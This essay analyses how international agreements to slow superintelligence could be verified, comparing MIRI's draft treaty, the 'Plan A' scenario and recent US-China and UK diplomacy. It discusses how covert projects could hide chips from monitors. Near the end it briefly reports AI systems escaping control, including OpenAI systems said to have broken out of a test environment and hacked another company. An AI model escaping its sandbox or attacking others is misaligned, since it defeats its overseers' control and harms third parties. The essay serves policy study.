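First, each country would declare its data centres and how many chips they contain. The others would compare the list with satellite images, electricity use and the chipmakers' sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The main clue is the cooling equipment. Smaller data centres may look like any other building.

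Next, inspectors would follow every new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. This is easier because few companies are involved. TSMC makes nearly all the chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the special memory they need. If inspectors lost track of the chips from a factory, governments could stop production there. But this step does not cover chips that someone bought and hid before the agreement.

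The third step is to check what the declared chips compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to do this. Security features inside a chip could record its work. Devices on the cables between chips could copy the traffic and compare it with what the owner declared. Sensors could measure how much power the chips use, while inspectors repeat samples of the declared work on a computer that both sides trust. If a developer says that a training run kept 1,000 chips busy for a month, but the repeated samples imply that it needed only 600, the developer has to explain what the other 400 were doing.

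Finally, governments can rely on people to detect violations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections of data centres as usable now, but they take a lot of work and cannot be continuous. Governments can also interview staff, protect whistleblowers and spy on each other. None of these methods needs new technology. Their success depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal those people are and how well they lie.

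| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations, satellites and sales records | Large data centres missing from the list | Small sites and smuggled chips |
| Tracking new chips | Chips that never reach a declared site | Chips sold before the agreement |
| Monitoring what chips compute | Forbidden training at declared sites | Anything at an undeclared site |
| Inspections, interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects of any kind | Small projects with loyal staff |

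Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually combine six largely independent methods of exposing violations, three technical and three that rely on people. If each had a 40% chance of exposing a violation, the three human methods would together catch about 78% of violations, and all six about 95%. But a government that staffed its secret project with fanatics would weaken all three human methods at once, and the technical methods work only on chips whose location is known. Baker and colleagues also warn that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have never faced a serious attempt to defeat them.

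Limits on research are harder to check than limits on chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that research needs relatively few chips and leaves little other physical trace. It suggests secure channels for whistleblowers, searches approved by an international judge, and sting operations in which agents pretend to recruit scientists for an illegal project. The Acheson-Lilienthal board thought that police methods like these could not control atomic energy on their own, even though nuclear work leaves physical traces.

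### MIRI's agreement

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead it through a joint council and press other countries to join. People could keep using existing AI, and developers could still build specialised systems, such as those for self-driving cars.

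The agreement bans training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored data centre. An H100 at half its top speed does about 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision calculations a second, so sixteen of them would pass the lower threshold in about a week but need about two years to reach the banned size. The chip limit therefore protects the ban fairly well, but someone with a small private cluster could skip the approval for a medium-sized run without much risk of discovery.

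Scher and colleagues propose restricting research because a single idea can make a limit on computing ineffective. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for a given result about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Officials would keep in touch with the few thousand or tens of thousands of people who have the skills for this research, and would check that approved training runs used only approved methods.

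They acknowledge that the treaty would give up the American lead, forgo some benefits of AI and create powers that a government could abuse, but they think a superintelligence controlled by one company or government would be a far greater threat to freedom. If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions. They could then go on to disrupt its project, which would bring back many of the dangers of sabotage.

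### Plan A

*AI 2040* is the most detailed alternative. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in July 2026. The group calls the scenario "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The two countries agree in 2029 to put nearly all AI chips in data centres that the other side can monitor. They let AI improve, but only up to a ceiling that they raise together. In 2035 they pause development at systems about as good as the best human experts, and use many of those systems to work on alignment. If alignment is still unsolved after five years, the pause can continue.

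Developers also have to publish their research, including how they train their models, though customers' conversations with AI stay private in principle. Publishing the research would let outsiders notice dangerous work quickly and let other companies and countries catch up.

The most unusual part of Plan A lets each country destroy the other's new data centres if the deal fails. By then both countries would have far more chips than when they signed it. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explains that a country that was a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033. The chips could stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival. Or the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where each could seize the other's without attacking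 the other's homeland.

This would make sabotage less likely to start a war than under MAIM. It is also a reasonable answer to the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan, since a failed deal would leave each side with roughly the chips it had at the start. But no one can destroy published research. The United States would permanently lose its lead in knowledge, and in 1946 knowledge was among the things it planned to hand over last.

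| | Baruch Plan | MIRI's agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Uranium, reactors, weapons research | Chips, large training runs, AI research | Chips and the pace of AI progress |
| Who runs the facilities | An international authority | Their owners, under inspection | Their owners, under inspection |
| What the leader gives up | Its bombs and secrets, at the end | Its lead | Its lead and its research secrets |
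| Response to cheating | Punishment that no veto can stop | Sanctions, then disruption | Destruction of new data centres |

### Checking Plan A's numbers

Kokotajlo says that about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres that companies could declare. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a contributor to the scenario, says that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Both figures come from the same team, so they are not independent evidence.

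Public records fall well short of 99%. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips (78%) to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings that house only 15%. Of the chips it could not trace to a company, it attributes 1.12 million to China. These figures don't refute Kokotajlo, because Epoch looked only for very large sites and had to use public information, while governments could demand sales records and send inspectors. But they do show that the 99% is a forecast of what a determined search would find.

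Smuggling makes such a search harder. Kokotajlo worries that the Chinese government may not know where all the smuggled chips in China are. Even if it wanted a deal, it could then be unable to prove its honesty, and American officials would suspect that the missing chips were in a secret project.

Whether 99% is enough depends on the agreement. One percent of today's chips is about 200,000. At the speed assumed above, that many hidden chips could in principle do 10<sup>24</sup> calculations in under an hour and a half. MIRI's cap therefore requires the hidden share to be far below 1%. Plan A can tolerate a hidden 1% because it allows the open projects to stay far ahead.

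*Additional research for Plan A* estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence of it. The middle estimate equals 1.5 million H100 chips. China could divide those among 150 sites of 10,000 each, about the size at which satellites stop detecting sites reliably. The research team says it is substantially uncertain about all this, and its members disagreed while writing.

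The other estimate is that monitoring equipment would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre. That is $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion data centre, which is little for a government to pay for protection against a superintelligence. The estimate is plausible for cables, sensors and a few trusted computers, but no tested system exists to confirm it, and Astral Codex Ten says the technology would take one or two years to get ready. Baker and colleagues also warn that some insecure chips might need replacing. The estimate seems to leave out the cost of inspectors, moving old chips and building in Mongolia, which is more expensive.

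### Secret projects and the passing of time

Plan A's main defence against a secret project is that the project would be slow. The team imagines one under a Chinese hydroelectric dam, with smuggled chips and its own power supply. According to Astral Codex Ten, a project with the hidden 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

Kokotajlo adds that people who doubt this should worry even more about having no deal, because if a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years, the giant open ones could do so in months. That is a good argument against continuing without a deal, but it does not make the deal any safer. If small projects are that fast, the agreement would have to be at least as strict as MIRI's.

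A longer pause also lets a country that cheats catch up faster. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that have stopped developing AI while their stock of chips continues to double every six months. One is six months behind. If it starts cheating on the first day, it needs twelve months to reach the leader's level, because most of its earlier progress came from copying the leader, which has now stopped. If it starts after two years, it has so many more chips that it needs less than six months.

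The leader therefore has less and less time to notice and respond, and needs more and more monitoring to feel safe. In the model, once the time to respond falls below about seven months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the two countries gain from cooperating. The results depend heavily on what monitoring costs:

| Terms of the pause | How long cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 18.9 months |
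| Both sides also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

Plan A's pause is supposed to last 60 months. Gan stresses that the numbers are illustrative, and the ability to destroy new chips is meant to deal with this problem. But destruction helps only if a government notices the cheating and is willing to lose its own new data centres in return. The model gives a strong reason not to let chips accumulate during a pause. Tom Davidson, a researcher who has criticised Plan A, calls the extra chips "dry tinder".

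### Better algorithms

Publishing all research would help secret projects, which could use each new method the day they read about it. Plan A accepts this and proposes that regulators hold back better algorithms, so that AI improves mainly because the open projects have more chips. As the plan puts it, "Algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't".

One reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post wanted instead to restrict what AI researchers may tell each other, as governments already do with nuclear weapons research. Another proposed destroying the chip factories and the machines that equip them, and expected rebuilding to take ten to twenty years. This reader argued that governments are better at controlling factories than ideas, and that the long rebuilding time would give them a chance to repair a failed agreement. A Plan A author replied that this might be as good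 as Plan A or better, but that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would matter much more if nobody else had any.

On present evidence, slowing the supply of chips looks like the safer choice. It avoids the growing danger in Gan's model, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge ideas. But it would also reduce economic growth much more, which makes it harder to persuade either government to agree.

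### Who would decide, and who would want it

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In one scene, American and Chinese regulators disagree about whether a new training method is dangerous, and the two presidents shout at each other until one gives in. Governments might hesitate to let a rival destroy much of their economy without first knowing how disputes would be resolved. One of Plan A's authors answered that even a loose arrangement would be better than the present race, and invited the critic to propose something better.

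The same critic argues that both sides in the Cold War had radar that could detect a missile attack, whereas the nearest equivalent for a superintelligence might be a panel of experts, who often disagree, reaching a consensus that a rival was about to produce one. A government would then be less likely to use its power to destroy data centres to stop a superintelligence, and its rival would worry more that it might use that power for something else, such as winning a trade dispute. The critic is also alarmed about privacy, since inspectors who can see everything an AI system does could read what citizens ask it.

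It is also unclear whether any government would sign. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to do so. Kokotajlo puts the chance of something like Plan A at 5% to 20%. He thinks that China's leaders may believe time is on their side, and that the American government may see no reason to stop while it is ahead. In the roughly 100 war games his team has run, the two countries often agreed to shut down their data centres, but usually after an AI had already escaped control.

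Weak political will is the best argument against relying on a treaty, but it doesn't justify building a friendly AGI instead, because a government that doesn't take the danger seriously enough to negotiate is also unlikely to be careful enough about alignment.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He suggests requiring the companies to devote 80% of their computing power to serving customers and 20% to research and training, which perhaps take half today. He guesses this would slow progress by a quarter to a half, and argues that Chinese developers would gain little because they learn so much from American models. No foreign government would need to agree, so this could start long before a treaty.

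### Where diplomacy stands

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which is due to meet by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that some people compare the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". It is unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to tell the other.

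The superpowers answered such questions for nuclear weapons in 1971, eight years after setting up their hotline, when each promised to notify the other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. An equivalent agreement for AI would have to specify, for example, whether the United States should have told China when OpenAI's systems broke out of their test environment in July and hacked another company. A warning could prevent a disastrous mistake, since the victim of an escaped system might otherwise take the incident for an attack by a government.

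The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should be involved in decisions about major military actions. This extends an understanding from November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The rule is sensible, but neither government can easily check whether the other obeys it. An officer who has ten seconds to approve an AI's recommendation is involved in the decision but has too little time to assess it properly.

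Neither the September agreement nor the November understanding limits how capable an AI system may be, how many chips a country may use or what research its companies may do, and neither provides for inspections. The United States tightened its controls on chip exports three days before the Shenzhen meeting, so the two governments are still competing over chips, which they would have to count under an agreement that set limits.

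Britain has proposed a broader agreement. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a speech the UK Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). In 2027, Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Burnham wants to use the presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

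Disclosure and independent checks would be the most useful parts of the Compact, because MIRI's agreement and Plan A would both need them. If the Compact persuaded governments to report incidents in a common format and let outsiders examine their companies' most capable models, inspectors would get practice before a ban depended on them. If it contained only principles, it would be more like the UN resolution of January 1946, which every government could support because it postponed deciding the order of the steps.
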